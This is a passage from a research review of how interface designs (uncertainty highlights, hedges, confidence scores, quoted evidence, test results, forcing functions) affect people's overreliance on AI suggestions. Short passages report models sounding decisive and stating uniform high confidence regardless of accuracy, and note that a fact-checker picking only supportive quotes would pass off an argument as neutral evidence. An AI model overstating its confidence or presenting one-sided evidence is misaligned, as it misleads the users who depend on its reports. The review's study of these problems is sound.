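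Their second experiment gave 120 people the language model and varied only the colouring of its measurements. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements coloured red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the rest coloured green. On the comparison where the model tended to be wrong, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% with red alone and 58% with red and green. Accuracy on the two easy comparisons was high in all three groups.

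The highlights made people check selectively, which is stronger evidence than the rise in accuracy alone. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at people who began by asking the model to compare the two cars directly. Among those with highlights, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second comparison, where the model was usually right, and 15 of 31 did on the third, where it was usually wrong. In the plain-text group, only 2 of 19 followed up on either comparison.

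But the conditions were close to ideal. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for everything except the first query of the last task, so most errors had a red mark, and asking again would produce the right answer. Even so, more than 40% of people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

Both experiments used token probabilities, which were useful for facts about cars but not for code. One likely reason is that a car has only one correct length, so probability spread over several numbers reflects uncertainty about the fact, whereas probability spread over several variable names reflects only uncertainty about the wording.

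In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. Everyone saw the same answers, with one of three uncertainty displays or none. The first display gave a single score for the whole answer. The second split the answer into a diagram of its claims and arguments, with a score for each. The third shaded improbable words in red.

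| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 0.90 |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 0.60 |
| Score for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 0.87 |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 1.02 |

The $d'$ values come from the agreement rates. None of the displays significantly changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Shaded words made people agree with the AI system more overall, which is surprising because the shading was meant to show doubt. Perhaps the unshaded words looked more trustworthy by comparison.

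Showing scores for each argument led people to check other sources less, the opposite of what a designer might hope for from showing doubt. People who saw the scores searched the web on about 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people without the display, and clicked fewer links. One wrote that they had not checked because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". People who saw the scores accepted wrong answers no more often than those without the display.

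Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that the model's overconfidence limited all three displays. They wanted to test the uncertainty scores that current methods produce, so they did not select answers for which those scores worked well. Each display also used scores produced in a different way, so we can't tell how much the level of detail mattered by itself.

### Errors without a highlight

People may assume that unhighlighted text has been checked. One programmer in the Codex experiment said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." If many people think this way, highlighting will help them catch the errors it marks but make them worse at catching the rest.

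Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many errors the highlights mark. Let $h$ be the share of errors with a highlight, $m$ the catch rate for those errors and $u$ the catch rate for the others. The overall catch rate is then

$h\,m + (1-h)\,u$

Suppose people catch 40% of errors when nothing is highlighted, and 60% of the errors that are highlighted. If half of all errors are highlighted, highlighting helps only if people still catch more than 20% of the others.

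By a rough calculation, highlighting made almost no difference to how often people in the Codex experiment edited unmarked code. With edit-based highlights, they left 87.1% of unmarked tokens unchanged. Without highlights, they left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged, but that figure includes the code that would have been highlighted, which needed more changes. The published figures imply that this code made up about 23% of the total. People without highlights left 53.5% of it unchanged, so they must have left about 87% of the rest unchanged.

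A highlight also can't mark code that is missing. In one task, the code lacked a step for a special case that the unit tests didn't cover. Some people fixed everything else but submitted the code without that step, including three of the nine who saw edit-based highlights and two of the eleven who saw none. The groups are too small to tell whether highlights made the omission more likely. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest putting marks in the margin where code may be missing.

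The hardest errors to mark are those the model makes every time, as Sonnet did on the unsafe household plans. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages of a model's answer, warns that scores based on repeated answers show the least uncertainty for these errors.

Detectors that compare an answer with its source can catch some of these errors. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tested one on 10,066 passages that people had labelled as unsupported, and it marked all or part of the passage in 74.9% of cases. A language model reviewed the 2,524 misses and classed 64% as labelling errors, which leaves about 900 genuine misses, most often overgeneralisations and unsupported details. That is roughly one in nine of the real errors, if the passages the detector marked were labelled correctly. People can also easily overlook a claim about "patients" where the source says "some patients",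 so the errors without a highlight may be harder than average for them to catch.

A trial of a highlighting interface should therefore include planted errors that the highlights miss. We can learn little about unhighlighted errors from the car experiment, because the researchers had most of the errors highlighted.

### Verbal hedges

A chatbot can express doubt in the answer itself, with phrases such as "I think" or "it's most likely", but by default models have tended not to. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that they sound decisive instead of expressing doubt, and describes a 2023 test in which their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of how good their explanations were.

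Hedges also need to appear on the answers that are more likely to be wrong. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three 2024 models to answer exam questions in five languages and say how certain they were. About 15% of the confidently worded answers from GPT-4o, the best of the three, were wrong, compared with 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest. Answers from the two Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful, so their hedges did little to show which answers were likely to be wrong.

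The same hedge can affect people's reliance on an AI differently depending on the language. Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual speakers difficult geography questions with the start of an AI answer, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. The same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers hedge more in ordinary conversation, so they probably see a hedge as a weaker sign of doubt. A product that only translates its warnings may give people in different countries different impressions of its reliability.

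Leaving out the hedge affects how much people rely on an answer. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people rely even more on plain answers than on emphatic ones such as "It's definitely". Models mostly give plain answers unless asked to do otherwise, so people tend to rely most on their usual style.

When hedges have an effect, their wording matters. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, earlier research found that "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. The first-person version also improved accuracy on medical questions, but those questions had only two possible answers, so anyone who doubted the AI system's answer knew what to choose instead. A programmer who doubts a line of code still has to work out what is wrong with it.

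A developer can base the wording of answers on the model's internal confidence, so that hedges appear where errors are more likely. In an experiment described by UC Irvine (2025), researchers did this for low, medium and high confidence, using "I am not sure the answer is A" for the lowest level. If the model's confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, the wording will be too.

Explaining an AI system's uncertainty may have little effect on people's confidence in their decisions or their reliance on the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared an explanation of the system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, and no explanation in an experiment with about 200 people. People were somewhat more confident in their decisions when the system's certainty was high. But average confidence was between 5.7 and 5.8 out of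 7 in all three groups, and the groups reported similar reliance on the system.

### When two assessments agree

An interface can also suggest confidence by showing that separate assessments reached the same conclusion. The preregistered used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested whether this helps people catch errors. Each of its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model had assessed each car from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones.

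The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether the separate verdicts agreed or disagreed. The advice was therefore no more likely to be right when the separate verdicts agreed.

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate verdicts agreed** | | | |
| Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% | 0.23 |
| Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% | 0.17 |
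| **Separate verdicts disagreed** | | | |
| Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% | 0.40 |
| Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% | 0.42 |

Showing agreement made people follow the advice more often whether it was right or wrong, so they caught a third fewer errors. (The $d'$ values, again calculated from the rates, hardly changed.) Showing disagreement had almost no effect, though the researchers had expected it to be more useful.

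Agreement between two assessments is strong evidence when they are independent. In the experiment, both came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice, but participants may have counted them as two opinions. A coding assistant that reports "two checks passed" could mislead programmers in the same way if both checks came from the model that wrote the code.

The result for disagreement is harder to interpret. Participants never found out whether they had judged a car correctly, and nothing on the screen explained what a disagreement meant. They may have ignored it or not looked at the separate verdicts, but the software didn't record where they looked, so it's unclear which. Ignoring disagreement was the right thing to do with the cars, because it didn't predict errors there, and the mistake was to trust agreement. People might learn to use disagreement in a product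 where it does predict errors.

### More accurate decisions without better judgement

A confidence display can improve people's accuracy just by leading them to follow a system that is usually right. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which overstating an AI system's confidence made people more accurate.

This makes it hard to interpret a comparison of six displays for diabetes meal planning. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) asked 108 people 20 questions each. People answered each question alone, then with an AI suggestion, and then with one of the displays added. The displays were a text explanation, a visual explanation, confidence levels, a way for people to enter their own confidence, questions from the AI system, and a chart of how well the person and the AI system had done so far.

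Showing the AI system's confidence levels significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.004), and the levels took little effort to read. Neither questions from the system nor having users enter their own confidence significantly improved accuracy. The results for the explanations are unclear because the paper labels them inconsistently and gives two different significance levels for visual explanations.

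Chen and colleagues don't report how often people caught errors with each display. People alone were right about 65% of the time and the AI system about 78%, so a display could improve accuracy just by making people agree with the system more often. Even before a display appeared, people whose own answer was right gave it up for a wrong suggestion 46% of the time. Only 18 people used each display, and they had already answered the same question twice. The simple display's good result is encouraging, but it isn't good evidence that showing confidence helps people resist bad advice.

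### When confidence helps people tell right from wrong

Before recruiting users, a team can compute confidence scores for a sample of suggestions it already knows are right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones score lower. The sample should include the mistakes that matter most, because a score that separates good code from nonsense may still not distinguish a correct `>` from an incorrect `>=`.

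People also have to learn what the score means in practice. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, people watched coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI system's claim about which colour was most common, with a confidence score. The colours were equally common, so people could judge the claim only by the score. The AI system was right half the time, and after each round people found out whether they had judged it correctly.

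| Confidence scores | Accuracy in the first ten rounds | Accuracy in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that high scores meant errors | 42% | 69% |

People shown scores that were too high accepted 62% of wrong claims in the first ten rounds, but only 19% in the last ten. By the end, people with badly calibrated scores did as well as the first group, because the scores still separated right claims from wrong ones. Reversed scores were much harder to learn, and 44% of people in that group never learned to use them.

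This is good news for designers whose scores are miscalibrated, but the experiment made learning unusually easy. Someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time, and feedback came immediately. The shop's programmer may hear about the shipping error weeks later from an angry customer, or never. People also tend to trust the system before they get any feedback. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants initially took a confidence of 50% to mean that the AI system was right about 65% of the time. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, reliance was 83% on the first trial. Where natural feedback is slow, practice examples with known answers could help.

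Finally, the person must be able to do something useful with a warning of low confidence. Xu and colleagues picked out 191 items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The model was right on only 37.7% of the ones they used for testing, so a warning to distrust it would have been correct. But people working without help were right on only 28.4% of the same items, so the warning alone would have made their answers worse. In the car experiment, by contrast, one more query usually brought up the right measurements. A highlight on the `>` is useful to the shop if the programmer can find out whether an order of exactly 50 dollars should ship free.

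## Making output easier to check

An interface can often reduce the time and effort it takes to check a suggestion, without any change to the model. The shop's programmer might need ten seconds or half an hour to find out whether an order of exactly 50 dollars should ship free. If the assistant shows the shop's shipping policy beside the suggested line, the programmer only has to compare the two. If the policy is in an old email, they will probably press Tab without checking.

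Suppose 10% of suggested lines are wrong and catching a wrong one saves an hour of work later. Reading a line closely takes three minutes and exposes the error in 40% of wrong lines. On average, the reading saves $0.10 \times 0.40 \times 60 = 2.4$ minutes, which is less than the three minutes it takes. Now suppose the assistant shows what the line does with orders of $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01. Looking at the results takes 15 seconds and exposes the error in 90% of wrong lines, so it saves 5.4 minutes on average. A sensible programmer would skip the close reading but look at the results.

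### Explanations that give away a mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues designed their maze experiments to test this idea. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, using suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw an explanation in the form of a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake.

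The path's effect depended on the size of the maze. On a 10-by-10 grid, which people could easily solve themselves, it made no difference to overreliance. On a 50-by-50 grid, where following the path was much less work than finding the way out, it reduced overreliance. The researchers had expected a reduction on 25-by-25 grids too, but didn't find one.

In the next experiment, some participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted line. The directions contained the same information, but people had to trace the route themselves. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted path and about the same as with no explanation.

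The researchers then made the mistakes as obvious as they could by turning the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit. The group was small, and a product that could detect these mistakes could correct the answer instead of marking it. Still, the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can plainly see is wrong.

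The last two experiments were about the benefit of checking. Overreliance fell when a correct answer paid 50 cents instead of one cent. People also put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

### Explanations that make advice more convincing

Explanations helped much less in an earlier set of experiments. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had 1,626 people either judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer reasoning questions from a law school admission test. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI system. For the law school questions, it was a short written argument. People who saw explanations accepted more of the AI system's answers, both right and wrong. The gains from accepting right answers and the losses from accepting wrong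 ones roughly cancelled out, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the system's confidence.

Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which the AI system was about as accurate as people. Earlier studies that found a benefit from explanations had used much more accurate systems, so people could improve their accuracy just by agreeing with the system more often, as they can with confidence displays.

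In a pilot with beer reviews, the researchers also tried highlighting the words that counted against the system's answer. This made people less inclined to follow wrong answers, but their overall accuracy was lower than when the highlights supported only the system's answer. The extra highlights could still help with a review that starts with praise and ends in disappointment, because a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading there.

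Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the effort of checking, since following an argument about a reading question takes about as much work as answering it. This is probably right, but the two kinds of explanation also differ in what a person can check them against. A person can check a maze path against the walls, which don't depend on the AI system's output, but has nothing similar to check a list of influential words against.

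We can call the highlighted path evidence and the written case for an answer an argument. An argument gives reasons to accept a suggestion, and a person can test it only by working through the reasoning again. Evidence is something that would look different if the suggestion were wrong. For the faulty line `return total > 50`, the assistant might write this argument: "Orders that reach the 50-dollar threshold ship free." That is a good description of the rule the shop wants, but the line does something else. Evidence could be a record of what the line actually does:

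| Order total | Ships free? |
|---|---|
| $49.99 | No |
| $50.00 | No |
| $50.01 | Yes |

A programmer who knows the rule can see the fault in the middle row without reading any code. (They do have to be able to read the evidence. The full text of a command that an AI agent wants to run shows exactly what it will do, but only to someone who understands commands.)

### Evidence without a verdict

The most direct comparison of evidence and arguments comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid online raters whether sentences written by Google's chatbot were accurate. For each sentence, an AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out short quotes, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Software made sure the quotes matched the web pages word for word.

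The researchers compared ten groups of about 72 people each, who saw different parts of the fact-checker's work. They focused on 280 sentences for which its confidence was low. Its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of these, so people had a real chance to improve on them.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI verdict was right | Accuracy when the AI verdict was wrong | Overall accuracy | $d'$ |
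|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% | 0.85 |
| Search results and quotes | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% | 1.18 |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% | 0.95 |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. The $d'$ values count raters as accepting the AI verdict whenever their own answer matched it, even if they never saw it.)

Quotes helped people when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when it was right, but people then caught far fewer of its errors. That drop is stronger evidence than the difference in overall accuracy between the last two rows, which could be due to chance. Showing a verdict with a confidence score also made people significantly worse on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong, while a verdict alone had no significant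 effect.

Search results without the selected quotes made no difference. Raters could already search the web, so a list of results probably saved them little work, while a quote of a sentence or two could settle the matter. Providing quotes is useful because the AI system does the slow part of checking and leaves the conclusion to the person. But the system has to choose the quotes fairly. If it picked only those that supported its verdict, it would be presenting a one-sided argument as if it were neutral evidence. Jain and colleagues trained their system to look for contradicting information as well.

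Another group saw one full argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. These raters didn't overrely on the fact-checker, but they didn't benefit when it was right either, and their overall accuracy was 64.9%. They had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had tested similar designs with ChatGPT. Jain and colleagues summarise it as finding that people avoided overreliance when they saw retrieved passages. Arguments for both sides also reduced overreliance, but they made people reject more right answers.

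The DeepMind researchers also used people's answers to replace the AI fact-checker's least confident verdicts. The fact-checker alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 test sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when a majority of unaided raters decided the 280 uncertain cases, and to 91.3% when the raters had quotes. Passing uncertain cases to people helped more here than in most of the experiments by Shi and colleagues, because people judged those cases better than the fact-checker did. The gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences, since the researchers chose the confidence cutoff using the same sentences they tested on. Some of the raters with quotes also had more practice.

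The results changed as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotes no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and confidence, lowered it. A team that tests an interface only on newcomers could therefore keep a feature after it has stopped helping.

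Money reduced overreliance in the mazes but not in this experiment. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. Among those without AI help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong from about 61% to 67%. But people who saw the reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than people with no help and the same bonus. Perhaps effort helps more reliably in a maze, where anyone who looks long enough will find the broken wall, than with a disputed fact, where even a careful reader can believe a mistaken argument.

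### Putting the evidence within reach

People often don't look at evidence if they have to leave the interface to see it. In earlier studies of AI answers with links to outside sources, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put the evidence inside the interface. Their 208 participants each saw eight claims with an AI verdict, half of them wrong, and could click to open the two passages behind each verdict. Of the participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three never opened any.

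Participants accepted 73.4% of right verdicts and 35.7% of wrong ones, which is a $d'$ of about 1.0. We can't tell how much of this was due to the passages, because everybody had them. Rejecting a verdict was also unusually easy, because participants could choose "do more research" and move on to the next claim. In a real job they would have to do the research.

The experiment shows that explanations can take the place of reading the evidence. About 56% of people who got a written explanation along with the verdict and certainty score opened all the passages, compared with 83% of those who saw only the verdict and score. The people who got explanations accepted no more wrong verdicts than the others, so the explanations may have been good enough for these claims. But designers who want people to read the source should be cautious about putting a fluent summary above it.

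Evidence can also persuade people for poor reasons. Warren and colleagues left out the passages' sources so that people wouldn't judge the passages by reputation. Some participants tried to guess the source from the style, and some trusted passages more if they contained statistics. A quote makes a claim easier to check only if the person can tell whether the quote is reliable.

Designers could also show only part of a solution, so that people have to work out the rest. Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, summarise a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw a partial AI solution than when they saw no explanation, and even less when they saw the complete solution. This fits the maze results, because people might spot a mistake in any step they can see, and hidden steps take more work to check.

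### When the tests pass

Programmers can check code by running it, an option that most other work lacks. Automated tests run the code on chosen inputs and check whether the results are right. A programmer can read "all tests passed" in a second, but the message covers only the cases that somebody thought to test.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied what people do after they see that message. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself. Each solution had to pass automated checks before the participant could move on. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

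Each person got two tasks of each kind:

| | Agent's code | Automated checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Passed |
| Silent defect | Wrong | Passed |
| Visible failure | Wrong | Failed, with a comment that exposed the problem |

Participants readily identified the visible failures. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report a catch rate for these, which would mean little because nobody could continue until the checks passed. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

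One of the silent defects was very similar to the error in the shipping rule. The code was supposed to merge overlapping class times, but the agent had written `<=` instead of `<`, so the code also merged classes that ran back to back. Only one person in twelve fixed it. The easiest defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and nine out of twelve people fixed it.

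In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did not rely on the checks alone but also took steps such as running the code again or asking the agent about it. The table shows how these efforts turned out.

| How far people got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Used only the required checks | 6 |
| Did only general checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given | 23 |
| Looked into a likely problem, but not the actual one | 5 |
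| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Most failures happened because people didn't know what to test. In the billing task, someone could try a cancelled charge, get the right result and feel reassured. To expose the defect, they had to enter a charge and an equal refund and notice that the balance wasn't zero. Asking the agent to "check" its code was also easy, but it didn't ensure that anyone tried a refund.

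This is hard to explain by the effort of checking alone, because people did put effort into checking, but used checks that were unlikely to expose the error. After the first three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had been wrong, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to go beyond the required checks, but their checks were better chosen. Skill probably helped too, as the seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and the six beginners fixed 17%.

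A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so this evidence is weak.

The experiment can't show how much of the problem the passing checks caused, because it had no group without them. But one participant said of two sets of tests that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Many programmers would assume the same, usually with good reason, since code that passes its tests is more likely to be right than untested code.

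Tests can therefore be worth having even if they make people careless. Let $t$ be the share of errors that the tests expose, $c$ the share that people would catch without tests, and $c'$ the share they catch among errors that pass the tests. If people fix everything that fails, the tests reduce the number of errors that get through when

$(1-t)(1-c') < 1-c$

If people would catch 40% of errors without tests, then tests that expose more than 40% are an improvement even if people stop checking altogether. If the tests expose only 20%, people must still catch more than a quarter of the remaining errors for the tests to help. The danger is greatest when the tests cover little but the interface shows a large green tick when they pass.

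### Tests that need checking themselves

Coding assistants now write tests as well as code, and a test can contain the same mistake as the code. If the assistant got the shipping rule wrong, it may write a test that checks that a customer who spends exactly 50 dollars is charged for shipping, and the faulty line will pass.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such mistakes. Tests use assertions, lines of code that raise an error unless some condition holds, to decide whether a result is right. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers short functions with assertions written by older OpenAI models. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, a $d'$ of about 0.6. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way, and experience made no detectable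 difference.

In the most extreme case, a function was supposed to return the items two lists have in common, without repeats. The wrong assertion looked plausible but failed if one of the lists contained the same item twice. Only 10% of the programmers who saw it recognised it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function accepted it.

Some of the assertions came with a comment explaining them in plain English. Even comments that described the assertion exactly did not make the programmers' judgements more accurate, and people took about 20 seconds longer with an exact comment than with none. When a comment left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment and more confident than with no comment. A comment is one more thing to compare with the code, so it can add to the work of checking instead of reducing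 it.

Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning as they judged assertions. They often worked out a specific case that would break the assertion, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. They had less reason to look for such a case when an assertion looked right, so an interface could supply one.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that coding tools should show what passing checks establish and which requirements remain untested. They haven't tested this idea, but their results make it worth testing. For the shipping rule, "2 tests passed" could become "Passed for orders of $20 and $80. Not tested at $50." Without the second sentence, people may assume that untested behaviour is fine, as they may with text that isn't highlighted.

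The tool could also run the missing case itself. Even without the shop's policy, it can detect that the line compares the total with 50 and test orders just below, at and just above that amount. It can then show the three results for the programmer to check. It should pick only the few inputs where the outcome changes, because a long list of results would be tedious to read.

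## Requiring deliberation before acceptance

People may skip a check even when it is quick. The shop's programmer can press Tab without looking at the three test results. Cognitive forcing functions make it harder to accept a suggestion without thinking about it.

The idea comes from medicine, where it takes forms such as checklists, pauses before settling on a diagnosis, and having the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, cite evidence that steps like these improve diagnoses more than teaching doctors about common errors of reasoning. AI interfaces use five main versions:

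| Procedure | What the programmer does | Intended mental step |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Types a shipping rule, then sees the assistant's line | Reach a view before the suggestion can influence it |
| Wait | Sees the line after a delay, such as 30 seconds | Form a guess during the delay and compare the suggestion with it |
| Ask for the suggestion | Clicks a button to see the line | Start on the problem alone, then read the suggestion with a purpose |
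| Decide item by item | Accepts or rejects each of several changes separately | Consider each change on its merits |
| Write a reason | Types why the line is right or wrong | Put the reasoning into words and notice gaps in it |

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) links each design to a psychological theory. Answering first should prevent anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. Letting people ask for advice should prevent reactance, the resistance that unrequested advice can provoke. But reactance makes people reject advice, so preventing it should mostly help them accept right suggestions, not catch wrong ones. Asking also takes little effort, as the film experiments showed.

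### Swapping ingredients with a faulty adviser

Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three procedures on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient similar in flavour. They chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. A simulated AI system suggested swaps and showed how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar the flavour would be. In a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

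Some participants worked without AI. Others saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence score when the system was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing functions: answering first with the option to revise, waiting 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image, or clicking a button to see the suggestion. Each person answered 12 scored questions with each of two randomly chosen designs.

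| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient to remove, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Also picked the best replacement when the AI system was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Followed the AI system's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

With forcing functions, people caught wrong ingredients 52% of the time, up from 36%. About half of those who rejected a wrong suggestion then made a mistake of their own, so only 27% of answers were right. People without AI did far better on the same questions, which means the forcing functions recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions.

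Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing functions, so people using them must have gotten fewer answers right when the AI was right. From the averages in the table, we estimate that they picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. $d'$ would then be roughly 0.5 with a forcing function and 0.2 without one. People became warier, but also somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

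The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another, so designers can't use the experiment to choose among them. In all three, people saw the photograph before any advice appeared, which may explain the benefit. Some of the benefit may also have come from people who never clicked the button and so never saw the wrong suggestion.

### Who benefits and who objects

One of the best-known findings about forcing functions has limited support. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On a five-point scale, people rated forcing functions as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 against 2.64). They trusted the AI system slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use the design often (3.62 against 3.78), but chance could explain both differences. They found the two kinds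 of design equally difficult, and they liked both more than having no AI at all.

The claim rests mainly on the finding that people who trusted or liked a design more did worse when the AI system was wrong. This correlation could mean that effective designs are unpleasant, but it could also mean that trusting people follow wrong advice whatever the design.

The researchers also asked whether forcing functions help some people more than others. They measured participants' need for cognition, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* defines as willingness to do demanding thinking that isn't required, and split the participants into a high and a low half.

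| When the AI system was wrong | Immediate suggestion | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|
| **High need for cognition** | | |
| Right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 2% | 11% |
| **Low need for cognition** | | |
| Right ingredient | 9% | 26% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement | 3% | 6% |

People who enjoy effortful thinking improved more than those who enjoy it less, especially on the complete answer, where the second group's improvement was not significant. Both groups improved substantially at picking the ingredient. Buçinca and colleagues tested the improvement within each group but not whether one group improved more than the other, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap still deserves attention because the people who enjoy effortful thinking were already much better at the task.

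People with a high need for cognition gained more from forcing functions, but rated them significantly lower than immediate suggestions for both trust and preference. The others rated the two about the same. If a team drops a forcing function because of complaints, those complaints may have come from the people it helps most. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter forcing functions for people with a low need for cognition, who seem to tolerate them, but they haven't tested this.

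### Answering before seeing the suggestion

Of the five procedures, answering first gives people the most information for judging a suggestion. A programmer who has just typed `total >= 50` and then sees the suggestion `total > 50` doesn't need to search the line for errors, because the difference between the two versions shows where to look. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they decided for themselves before seeing the AI system's recommendation.

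The benefit depends on the person's first answer being right. If the programmer also forgets the equals sign, the matching line looks like confirmation. In the meal experiment, people working alone picked the right ingredient in 49% of the cases where the AI system was wrong, so even someone who answered first and always kept their answer would have missed about half of them.

People often give in, as they did nearly half the time in the diabetes meal-planning experiment by Chen, Luo and Sra. But once people have committed to an answer, they may also defend it against good advice. People in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed strongly favoured their own answers, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much of this stubbornness came from committing. Even a little extra stubbornness could cause more errors than it prevents where the AI system is much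 more accurate than the person.

Answering before seeing the AI system's suggestion adds much more time in some jobs than in others. A doctor reading a scan has to look at it anyway, so recording a provisional diagnosis before opening the system's report may add only a few seconds. A programmer who answers first has to write the code, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. A quicker version is to have the programmer answer a question about one requirement, such as whether an order of exactly 50 dollars ships free, before seeing the suggested code.

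Experiments can also contain an accidental forcing function. Some researchers test explanations by asking participants to predict the AI system's output. Buçinca and colleagues point out that this task forces people to study the explanation, so it probably makes explanations look more useful than they are when people are making a decision and can ignore them.

### Deciding item by item and writing a reason

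Some writing tools let people accept a batch of changes at once. Designers could instead ask people to decide on each change separately, and could also ask for a reason. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec tested both approaches during a class at an American university.

Students in a data science course spent 20 minutes writing a proposal for analysing educational data. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then gave each student eight suggestions for improving it. Four were sound and four contained planted errors. The errors were an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, an irrelevant data source, an illogical reading of possible results, and a structure that didn't suit a proposal. The screen displayed a note that AI content can include mistakes.

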